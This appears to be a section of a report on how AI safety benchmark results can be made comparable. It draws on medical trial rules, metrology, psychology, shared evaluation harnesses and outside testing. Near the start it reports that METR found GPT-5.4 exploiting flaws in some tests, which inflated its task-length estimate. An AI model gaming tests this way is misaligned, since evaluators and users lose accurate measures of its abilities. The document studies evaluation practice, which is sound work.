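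Checks for cheating can greatly change a result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task would take a person. It first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tests, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

Evaluators should also identify the exact system they tested, because a product name may not be specific enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page says that many cybersecurity and biology questions go to less capable models if Fable's safeguards flag them. A low score on a biology test could therefore reflect Fable's own answers, refusals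 or a weaker model's answers.

OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test propensity, which includes how often a model responds harmfully under ordinary use. Its guidance is therefore least developed for some of the scores that readers compare most often.

Neither list includes the items in the last two rows of the table. STREAM includes results under alternative test conditions, which could reveal part of a search, but a developer could satisfy every listed item and still report the best of 20 prompts without mentioning the other 19. A developer could supply the missing information in two sentences: "We tried 20 prompts on 100 items and chose the one with the lowest harmful-response rate. We then ran it once on 400 new items."

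## What other sciences require before results are compared

A developer that had really tried 200 prompts could still write those two sentences, and readers could not tell. Similarly, outsiders once saw only the results that drug companies chose to publish. Medicine now expects researchers to put their plans on record first. Psychology and metrology, the science of measurement, have their own rules for deciding when results are comparable. Some of these rules would work for safety benchmarks almost unchanged, but others depend on conditions that AI testing does not meet.

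### Registering the plan in advance

A drug trial may record blood pressure, heart attacks, hospital stays, deaths and quality of life. If the drug does nothing and the researchers test five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. A team that picks its main outcome after seeing the results can therefore present a useless drug as a success. Under preregistration, researchers file a dated record of the main outcome and their planned analysis before they collect data. They may still analyse other outcomes, but readers can see which ones they added later.

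A preregistration for a safety benchmark would list the model version, items, settings, number of attempts, judge and selection rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Under its approach, evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. However, the network's guide mainly covers automated capability tests and excludes tests of propensity and safeguards.

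Testers who need to search for good settings cannot list them in advance, but they can register how they will search. The Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. These rough guides work poorly for small safety benchmarks, because a 200-item benchmark would leave only 40 to 60 items for the final result. Even if the model failed none of them, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate would be between 5% and 7.5%.

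Registration is also easier to cheat on in AI than in medicine. A company would struggle to run a drug trial in secret and register it afterwards, because a trial takes years and involves many hospitals, whereas a benchmark run may take an afternoon. Registration is therefore most convincing before the evaluator has the model or before anyone has written the test items. It can also reveal honest mistakes, as when Gringras's registered plan for the scaffold study showed that the output limit was half what it should have been.

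### Reporting what actually happened

Medicine has a separate rule for the final report, because trial reports often left out details that readers needed. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version of a standard that dates from 1996. It has a checklist of 30 items and a diagram showing what happened to the participants. Several items have close counterparts in benchmark testing:

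| CONSORT 2025 asks for | Counterpart for a safety benchmark |
|---|---|
| Registration number and date | The same |
| Where to find the protocol and analysis plan | Where to find the evaluation protocol and code |
| Important changes after the start, with reasons | Any new judge, new prompt or dropped items |
| How the treatments were actually given | Token limits, tools and safeguards during the run |
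| Who is in each analysis, and how it handles missing data | Which answers count, and how empty ones score |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator's ties to the developer |

The fourth row would have revealed that Orcetra overran its nominal time limit.

A trial's flow diagram shows how many participants were lost at each stage from enrolment to analysis. A similar diagram for Gringras's study would show the 2,696 answers dropped from the revised paper and why each was removed. Readers can't see such losses in a system card that gives only a percentage.

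Some evidence suggests that the checklist helps. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which compared journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that do not. Trials in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. Endorsement may not be the cause, since journals with higher standards may be more likely to endorse the checklist.

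Medical journals can reject a paper that omits required details, but AI developers publish their own system cards, so a regulator or a large customer would have to enforce a reporting checklist. The form of such a checklist is also unsettled. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members consider report templates useful but have not agreed how flexible they should be.

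### Saying exactly what the score estimates

Two trials can answer different questions even if both report everything. Suppose a fifth of patients stop taking a drug because of side effects. One team might count their actual outcomes, another might count them as treatment failures, and a third might estimate how they would have done if they had stayed on the drug. In 2019 the international body that coordinates drug regulation issued a guideline, ICH E9(R1), asking companies to define the estimand (the treatment effect they want to estimate) before choosing an analysis, and to say how they will handle events such as stopping the drug.

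Benchmark runs have interruptions too. A model may run out of tokens, or a product may pass the request to a weaker model, as Claude Fable can. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and gives 50 unsafe answers, 800 safe ones and 150 empty ones because it reached its token limit. Its score depends on the question:

| Question | Treatment of the 150 empty answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model answer unsafely under this limit? | Count them as safe | 5.0% |
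| How often are its completed answers unsafe? | Leave them out | 5.9% |
| How often does it fail to give a safe answer? | Count them as failures | 20.0% |
| How often would it answer unsafely with enough tokens? | Run them again with a higher limit | Between 5% and 20% |

All four questions are reasonable, and two developers could use the name "harmful-response rate" for any of them. Each developer can state in one sentence which question it means.

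The population is harder to define for a safety benchmark than for a medical test. Doctors can count and sample patients with a disease, but nobody has a list of the harmful requests people will send next year. The test task may also differ from the real one. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Its success is not direct evidence that it could help someone work out why an experiment had failed.

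### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

The earlier gap between model A's 5% failure rate and model B's 8%, on 200 items each, is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two are equally safe, as B's developer might claim. B's true failure rate could be almost 8 points higher than A's, at the top of the 95% confidence interval for the difference. Small tests make such claims easier because even large differences may not be significant. If one model fails none of 20 items and another fails four, the difference is still not significant (Fisher's exact test gives $p \approx 0.11$).

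Medical researchers face this problem when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works as well as the standard one. They use an equivalence test, which presumes an important difference, rather than no difference, until the data show otherwise. Before the trial they set a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they consider unimportant. They claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For A and B, that interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so a test with a margin of 2 points would not support a claim of equivalence.

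A non-inferiority test asks only whether the new treatment could be worse by more than $\delta$. This fits claims such as "similarly safe or safer", the phrase in the European Commission's chapter. Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 5% and answer different items. With a 2-point margin, a one-sided significance level of 2.5% and 80% power, each model needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(2\times0.05\times0.95)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}860 \text{ items}.$$

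A 1-point margin would take about 7,450 items. Testing both models on the same items can greatly reduce the number needed. If both models fail on the same 4% of items and each fails alone on another 1%, about 390 items are enough for the 2-point margin.

Evaluators should also choose the margin before they see the results. A fixed number of points works badly when failures are rare, because a 2-point margin would let a failure rate triple from 1% to 3%. A limit on the ratio of the two rates may work better in that case. Small losses can also add up if a developer compares each release only with the previous one. After five releases, each 2 points worse than the one before, the model would be 10 points worse than the original. Trial statisticians call this biocreep, and comparing every release with the same reference model prevents it.

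Equivalence tests are also easier to pass when the benchmark is poor. If a judge shows only 60% of a real gap, as in the earlier example, a 3-point gap would shrink to 1.8 points, which is inside the 2-point margin. Testers therefore need to show that their benchmark can detect a difference, for example by including a model known to be less safe.

### Same laboratory, different laboratories

When a buyer and a seller both measure the sulphur in a shipment of fuel, they will get slightly different results. They need to know how large a difference is normal. The international standard ISO 5725 answers this by separating two kinds of variation. Repeatability is the variation when one laboratory measures the same material again with the same method, equipment and staff. Reproducibility is the variation when different laboratories follow the same written method with their own equipment and staff.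 If $s_r$ is the standard deviation within a laboratory and $s_L$ the standard deviation between laboratories, then

$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2,$$

where $s_R$ is the reproducibility standard deviation. Single results from two laboratories should differ by more than $2.8\,s_R$ only about 5% of the time.

AI researchers often use "reproducibility" for running the same code again, which is closer to what metrology calls repeatability. A developer that reruns its own harness ten times has measured only the repeatability standard deviation, $s_r$, while readers who compare two developers' scores need the reproducibility standard deviation, $s_R$, which includes variation between laboratories.

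The nearest thing to an inter-laboratory study in AI is a pilot that the US, UK and Singapore safety institutes ran in late 2024, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They all tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Two of their benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The standard deviations below are calculated from the published scores:

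| Institute | GSM8K, first score | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Yet their first scores differed by up to 6.5 points. To find out why, the teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to their limits on reasoning length. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points.

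Under the ISO rule, the first scores imply that a difference of up to 9.5 points between two laboratories would not be unusual. After debugging, that limit falls to about 2.4 points. Both figures are rough because such studies normally involve eight or more laboratories.

A gap of 1.6 points remained between the UK and US institutes' results. That is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as separate samples. Both institutes used the same problems, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, and the gap may reflect a difference in method, such as the UK's different set of worked examples.

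The 9.4-point gap in SQuAD2.0 scores came from differences in method rather than bugs, so debugging could not have closed it. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and the US team spent extra time optimising its own. Unlike the other two teams, it also had the model reason before answering. The institutes suggested preregistering future experiments and agreeing in advance how to report negative results.

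### What the later joint exercises found

The pilot scored answers by comparing them with a known correct answer, which is rarely possible in a safety test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which did involve safety. It tested two open models in ten languages on requests about crime, privacy and copyright, and on attempts to get past their safeguards. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia independently repeated those in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups. Singapore also ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and considered the runs consistent enough to rely on one, whereas an ISO study would use a calculated limit instead of that judgement.

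The exercise also compared a judge model with human annotators. They disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers. On one set of 400 Japanese requests, the results were:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% | 12.8 points |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% | 7.5 points |

The judge flagged no acceptable answers, but it missed 40 of Model 1's 81 unacceptable answers and 19 of Model 2's 30. It ranked the models correctly but showed only about 60% of the gap between them, which would make it easier to claim that they were equivalent.

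The Japanese annotators could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided. Japan's team recommended hiding both, as medical researchers often hide who received which treatment. In the third exercise, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet. Disagreement was higher, ranging across languages from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for another. Hiding the verdicts may have contributed, but the tasks also involved agents using tools, which are harder to grade.

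Some differences between institutes were not errors. Canadian annotators reviewed the Cantonese answers with Canadian law in mind. One request concerned *The Waste Land*, whose copyright has expired in Canada, so the request no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law. Unlike a measurement of the sulphur content of fuel, a verdict about harm sometimes depends on the country where it is made. Laboratories can agree on such verdicts only if the protocol specifies whose law and standards apply.

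In one part of the third *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the UK, the EU and Australia tested the hacking ability of two open models. They first ran a shared baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent, then each varied different settings. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while changing the agent's prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect.

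Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered model E's average score on one benchmark by about 39% but hardly affected model F. (The summary of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed results show that E's score fell.) One likely reason for the difference is that F had additional settings that prevented it from choosing very unlikely words, so the two models did not have the same amount of randomness at the same temperature.

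The researchers also found faults in the tests themselves. Using a keyword search, they found signs of these in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. One task misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models could probably have worked around many of these problems. But if every institute uses the same faulty task, their scores can agree closely and all be too low.

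### Reference materials and proficiency tests

Metrologists guard against shared errors with reference materials, such as a blood sample with a certified cholesterol level. A laboratory that measures the sample can see how far its result is from the certified value. For judge models, the closest equivalent is a fixed set of answers with agreed human labels. Each developer could run its judge on the set and publish the error rates.

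A frozen open model could be a useful reference, even though no one can certify the true harmful-response rate of a whole model. Suppose developer A reports a rate of 6% for its own model and 12% for the reference model, while developer B reports 4% and 5%. B's model has the lower rate, but the reference scores suggest that B's protocol was much more lenient.

Adding 7 points to B's score would not correct it, for the same reason as with answer formats. Medical laboratories have a similar problem with processed blood samples, which can react differently from fresh blood. They call a reference material commutable if it behaves like the samples they want to measure. An old open model may not be commutable with a new one that reasons at length.

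Proficiency testing checks whether a laboratory gets good results in practice. An organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, which report their results without knowing the expected value. Each laboratory then gets a score

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is its result, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference value and $\sigma$ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score within 2 of zero is satisfactory, and one that is 3 or more away requires action.

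If an organiser had run the GSM8K pilot this way, with a reference value of 95.8% (the average of the debugged scores) and a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, the US would have scored 0.4, the UK −0.7 and Singapore's first attempt −3.9. Singapore would then have had to investigate. A safety scheme could send out either a model under a code name or a batch of answers to grade.

The organiser would have to make sure everyone tested the same thing. The International Network warns that companies hosting the same model may run it at different numerical precision, which can materially change what the model can do. Laboratories may also take more care when they know someone is checking them, so good results in a proficiency test don't guarantee careful work before every release.

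### Running every defensible analysis

A well-documented laboratory result can still depend on one arbitrary decision. In psychology, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* by asking 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

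The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed the specification curve, in which researchers list every analysis they consider defensible, run them all and plot the results in order of size. A tester comparing two AI models might combine three prompts, two temperatures, two token limits, three judges and two ways of counting empty answers. This gives 72 estimates of the difference between the models. The tester needs to collect only 12 sets of answers from each model, because changing the judge or the counting rule requires no new answers.

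If model A is safer in 70 of the 72 analyses, the ranking is robust to those choices. The ranking could still be due to chance, since all 72 analyses use the same items. To check, the tester can swap the two models' results on about half the items, chosen at random, rerun all 72 analyses and repeat this many times. If the swapped data rarely favour one model as consistently as the real data do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

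Parts of such a curve already exist for safety tests, including Zhang's results under 12 versions of the judge's instructions. Beyer and colleagues compared five reasonable ways of implementing one automated attack against Llama 3.1 8B, all with a system prompt. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and a developer could legitimately have published either figure.

A specification curve can hide bias in the list of analyses it includes, because someone has to decide which ones are defensible. A developer could add dozens of minor variations that favour its model, so the list should be preregistered. The analyses also need to estimate the same quantity, so one-attempt and 100-attempt rates belong in separate curves.

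### Checking that different measures agree

Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they check whether different ways of measuring it agree. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods. Two measures of the same trait should correlate strongly even if the methods differ, and more strongly than measures of two different traits that use the same method.

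A researcher could measure AI models' refusal of harmful requests and their truthfulness, using both a judge model and human graders for each. Suppose the judge's refusal scores correlate at only 0.3 with the human graders' refusal scores, but at 0.7 with the judge's own truthfulness scores. The judge's scores would then seem to reflect the judge more than either trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of eight benchmarks gives some reason to worry about this, since the three factors it found matched three types of judge.

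Psychologists can test hundreds of unrelated people, while a safety study may include a dozen models, some from the same developer. With 13 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, even if the models are unrelated. Two benchmarks may also disagree because "safety" covers several traits, which would be a reason to report separate scores, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results for fraud and privacy already suggest.

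### Disappearing models, leaked items, secrets and deadlines

Developers withdraw and update models, so a later team may not be able to repeat a test. Complete logs solve part of this problem. The International Network recommends keeping every input, output and judge verdict, along with the model version, hosting company, code version and settings. Another team can then grade the old answers with a new judge, but it cannot ask the old model new questions. To allow that, the developer would have to keep the model available to trusted reviewers, much as drug manufacturers keep samples of each batch.

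Publishing test items helps others repeat a test, but the items may end up in the training data of later models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends withholding some items and comparing a model's results on the public and secret ones. A model that does much better on the public items has probably learned from them. Developers can also use public items to generate similar training data, so the post argues that only withholding a large share would greatly reduce the risk. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new held-out sets regularly, such as every quarter. Scores from different quarters would then come from different items, so testers would need to retest older models or reuse some secret items to compare scores.

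Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about weapons or working methods for defeating safeguards. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, what they can tell trusted bodies such as governments, and what they can tell the developer. The public might get a description of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, while a government institute checks the items themselves.

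Developers can also register a plan without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that would change if anyone altered a word. A reviewer who later receives the plan can confirm that it matches the hash. However, a developer could register ten different plans and reveal only the one that makes its results look best, so a public registry would need to show how many plans each developer had registered for a test.

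Even when models are released quickly, a developer can do much of this work before the deadline by registering one standing protocol and then recording only the changes for each new model. If a release cannot wait, the developer can label its first results exploratory and publish a registered test later. The Network's guide leaves open which steps evaluators with limited resources should put first. The estimand and the selection rule take a few minutes to state, so even a developer on a tight schedule should include them, though it has more reason to skip a non-inferiority test with 7,450 items per model.

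## What shared harnesses and outside testers can fix

A shared harness saves a developer the time of writing its own test software. It comes with the benchmark items, prompts and scoring rules, so the developer only has to connect its model. If other developers use the same harness in the same way, many of the differences between their evaluation protocols disappear.

### What a harness settles

If two developers both run HarmBench, a harness needs a version number to load the same requests for each, because the benchmark has more than one version. Zhang's test of judge instructions used 400 HarmBench requests, while *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used a version with 321. *HELM Safety* lists the benchmark's risks as deception, fraud, violence and harassment, and does not mention copyright, the category behind most of the variation in Zhang's results. The July 2026 guide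 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers such as 1.0.0. The first digit changes when the test's design changes significantly, the second for smaller adjustments and the third for bug fixes.

The harness then puts each request into a prompt template and sends it with fixed settings, such as the temperature and the token limit. It also has to find the answer in each response. For a multiple-choice question, one harness may search the text for a letter, while another compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noticed conflicting scores for one LLaMA model on the same knowledge test. After a long investigation, they found that the scores came from different harnesses.

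For open-ended answers, the harness also stores the judge's instructions and cut-off. It should name the exact version of the judge model, because an update can change the scores. The harness logs every request, answer and verdict.

### What it leaves open

A shared harness doesn't limit the search budget. In the earlier example of two equally safe models, B could still have reported the best of its 20 runs even if A and B had used the same harness, items and judge. The logs would contain all 20 runs, but B would decide which ones to publish.

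A shared setting can suit one model better than another, and some settings mean different things for different models. "High" reasoning effort, for example, may produce far more reasoning in one company's model than in another's.

The harness receives only what the developer's interface returns. A refusal usually doesn't show whether the model itself refused, a separate filter blocked the answer or a weaker model replied, as can happen with Claude Fable.

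Someone also has to choose the benchmarks. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which testers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. A developer could run every benchmark correctly and still favor its own model by choosing the ones on which it does best.

### Four shared tools

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, tried to remove that last freedom by running the same five benchmarks on 24 models. Before then, developers and benchmark authors had published current results for only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, and 16 of the models had none. HELM Safety produced results for all 120. Its first version is now mainly of historical interest, since all 24 models date from 2024 or earlier. The wider HELM software is still one of the three widely used harnesses that IBM Research names.

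The other two are Inspect and EleutherAI's evaluation harness. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, includes many ready-made benchmarks and can run agents. The International Network recommends it to outside evaluators, along with Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote its harness mainly for open models. Hugging Face used it for a public leaderboard of these models until 2025.

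AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in late 2024, is a complete safety test rather than a general harness. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and provides separate ones for practice. It grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, largely by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models. A coarse grade discourages readers from overinterpreting small differences, but two nearly identical systems can still receive different grades if they are close to a boundary.

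### One science test in four libraries

A benchmark can appear in several shared libraries that each run it differently. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, compared how four libraries handled GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Yes | None | 0 |
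| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Two of the four come from the same company, so even a score "from OpenAI's code" could have come from either of two set-ups.

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of 3 points. If we treat the runs as separate samples, detecting a real difference between 74% and 80% with 80% power would take about 770 questions per setting. The experiment therefore can't show whether the choice of library matters for this model.

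There is better evidence that these differences are often small on simple tests. Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs. The differences can be larger on agent tests. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### The company that hosts the model

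Two testers using the same harness and the same open model can still get different scores if different companies host the model. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, and that others had lower token limits than they advertised. One host never received the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, the service passing on the requests, so gpt-oss performed the same there at all three levels of effort. These problems were more common with newly released models, which is when people most want independent scores.

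In this experiment, Epoch AI deliberately counted failed requests as wrong answers, so faulty hosting lowered the scores. On a benchmark of harmful requests, faulty hosting could instead make a model look safer if the harness counts empty answers as safe.

The interface a harness uses to call a model can also affect the model's score. Many harnesses use a standard interface because it works with nearly every model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service test through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one. A tester who used the standard interface for every model would have been consistent but still underestimated MiniMax's model.

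### A common record of results

More than two dozen harnesses are in use, and it seems unlikely that everyone will agree on one. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere have instead created Every Eval Ever, a shared format for recording results from any harness. Each record has four parts: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to read the score. Testers can also include the model's individual answers. A converter translates results from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into the format.

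The public database holds about 230,000 results. Collecting them showed that model providers identified the platform serving the model only 2% of the time and gave important settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. The format accepts incomplete records but can mark the gaps, so readers can at least see which settings are unknown.

When two results conflict, the database keeps both. Contributors cannot delete a record or quietly overwrite it, which makes it harder to withdraw a bad score after getting a better one. They can still run a test 20 times and submit one result. None of the four parts, as IBM describes them, covers the number of configurations tried, and adding this number would be an easy improvement.

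The team also reran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard. Most results agreed with the official ones, and the team traced the mismatches to faults in procedure. This is good evidence that shared software and full records can make a score repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the score measures safety. The database's coverage of tests with several agents is also still weak.

### Guidance from governments

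The International Network's guide comes closer to dealing with the search budget. It recommends that evaluators record each change they make while tuning a test, why they made it, how it affected the results, and which settings they discarded. A reader with that record could see how long the search was. The guide also recommends starting with small trial runs and reading transcripts, especially of failures.

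To detect faulty hosting, the guide also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. Epoch AI does something similar. This is sensible, but it could bias outside results towards the developer's own, because a tester who looks for bugs only when the scores disagree will tend to miss bugs that make them agree. Testers can guard against this by checking a sample of runs just as carefully when the scores match.

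The Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that NIST published as a draft in January 2026 and accepted comments on until the end of March. The Network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. NIST (2026) wrote that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of the same practices. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of test, and in November it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment.

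AI 800-2 concentrates on capabilities, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that it should give more weight to reliability. The Princeton researchers had run 14 leading models more than 500 times, repeating each task five times. They found that accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs as a setting to weigh against cost. They also want testers to reword the instructions and vary the conditions. This would improve safety scores, because a shared harness with one fixed prompt can keep producing the same unrepresentative result.

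### Whether every model should get the same set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the model has to work out for itself. It tests reasoning, not safety, but it has produced the clearest dispute about common set-ups. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has a Standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its alternative, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize calls both harnesses, but they differ mainly in their scaffolds, which control what the model can remember.

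OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues against the standard set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The scores tripled when OpenAI enabled two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed its conversations. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

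In September, ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both the Standard harness and the adapter. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000.

The two runs differed in reasoning effort as well as set-up. An October 2026 EconoTimes article about the two scores reports that the standard run used maximum effort and the adapter run used the "high" setting. More effort therefore can't explain the adapter run's higher score, although maximum effort might have hurt the standard run. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published a full table of the reasoning levels it ran, which lets readers compare scores at the same level.

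The pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% with the adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize statement that Mowshowitz quotes in his November post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The main argument for testing every model in the same set-up is that nobody has adjusted it to favour a particular model. If every model has only its own notes to rely on, a higher score must come from the model, not from a better memory system that its developer built. Epoch AI adds that customising a scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

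But a common set-up does not fully isolate the model. In the earlier notation, it removes $b_c$, the shift that affects every model equally, but leaves $e_{m,c}$, the extra effect specific to each model. If a model has learned to build on its earlier reasoning, its score drops more when the harness discards that reasoning. The 62.7% measures how well Astra solves the puzzles with only its notes. That is legitimate to measure, but customers who can switch on the other features will get results closer to 99.9%.

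The higher figure is the relevant one for a dangerous-capability test, since an attacker would use whatever memory and tools made the model most effective. For a propensity test, it makes sense to use the set-up customers have, even if it differs between companies.

### Reporting both numbers

Instead of choosing one set-up, a tester can run both and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapter score rose by only 0.1 points because it was already near the maximum, while the standard score rose by 7.6 points. Someone who saw only the adapter scores would have concluded that the models were equally good at the puzzles.

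Publishing both numbers also lets people choose which to quote. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as saturating the benchmark at 99.9%. This choice does the most damage in comparisons between companies. In another November post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard set-up. Comparing this with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would put Astra 21 points ahead, but Fable leads by almost 9 points when both use the standard set-up.

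Readers should therefore avoid comparing standard scores with adapted ones. Comparisons between adapted scores need further rules, because one company might spend two days on its adapter and another two months. A tester could give every developer the same practice tasks, deadline and limit on computing costs, then run the finished systems once on tasks nobody has seen. Without such rules, an adapted score is useful evidence of what a model can do but weak evidence that the model is better than a rival.

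If one model leads under both set-ups, the ranking is much more convincing than either result alone. If the order changes, the ranking depends on how people will use the models, and averaging the two scores would hide this.

### Taking the measurement away from the developer

The arrangement works better when someone other than the developer runs the tests. A developer could give an outside tester access to a model at least a week before release. The tester would run a standard protocol and, if the developer wished, the developer's own tools as well. The tester would promise in advance to publish the results at launch, whatever they were. Developers could not choose which run to report, and every model would get the same number of attempts.

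Car safety offers an encouraging precedent for outside testing. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Taking part is voluntary, and carmakers at first complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it within months. Manufacturers came to value good ratings because they helped to sell cars. Euro NCAP has made its tests harder over the years, and it warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. Many AI safety benchmarks could usefully include a similar warning.

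Financial auditing is a less reassuring precedent for outside testing. After the crash of 1929, the United States began to require listed companies to have independent auditors check their accounts, and common accounting rules followed. The companies still chose and paid their auditors. Enron's auditor, which also earned large consulting fees from the company, approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors.

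AI testers face the same problem if their income depends on the developers they test. Even when testers are honest, the published result can be misleading if the developer chooses which report to release. A developer that publishes only the lowest of five testers' results can gain as much from luck as one that picks the lowest of five runs of its own. Funding testers from several sources and keeping developers off their boards would help, but a promise to publish every result matters at least as much.

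### Access

Before a release, outside testers depend on the developer for access, and the model they receive may differ slightly from the one customers get. The developer may change the safeguards after the test, as OpenAI did when SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Fixing a weakness is a good reason to change them, but the tester then has to run the test again.

Outside testers' access has been improving. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says that major companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful.

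How useful outside tests are for comparing models depends heavily on what the testers may publish. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues pointed out that the UK institute had released results for five unnamed models, and that other researchers could not corroborate the tests outside groups had run on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Such tests may have helped the developers and governments that saw the details, but a customer choosing between two models could make little use of them.

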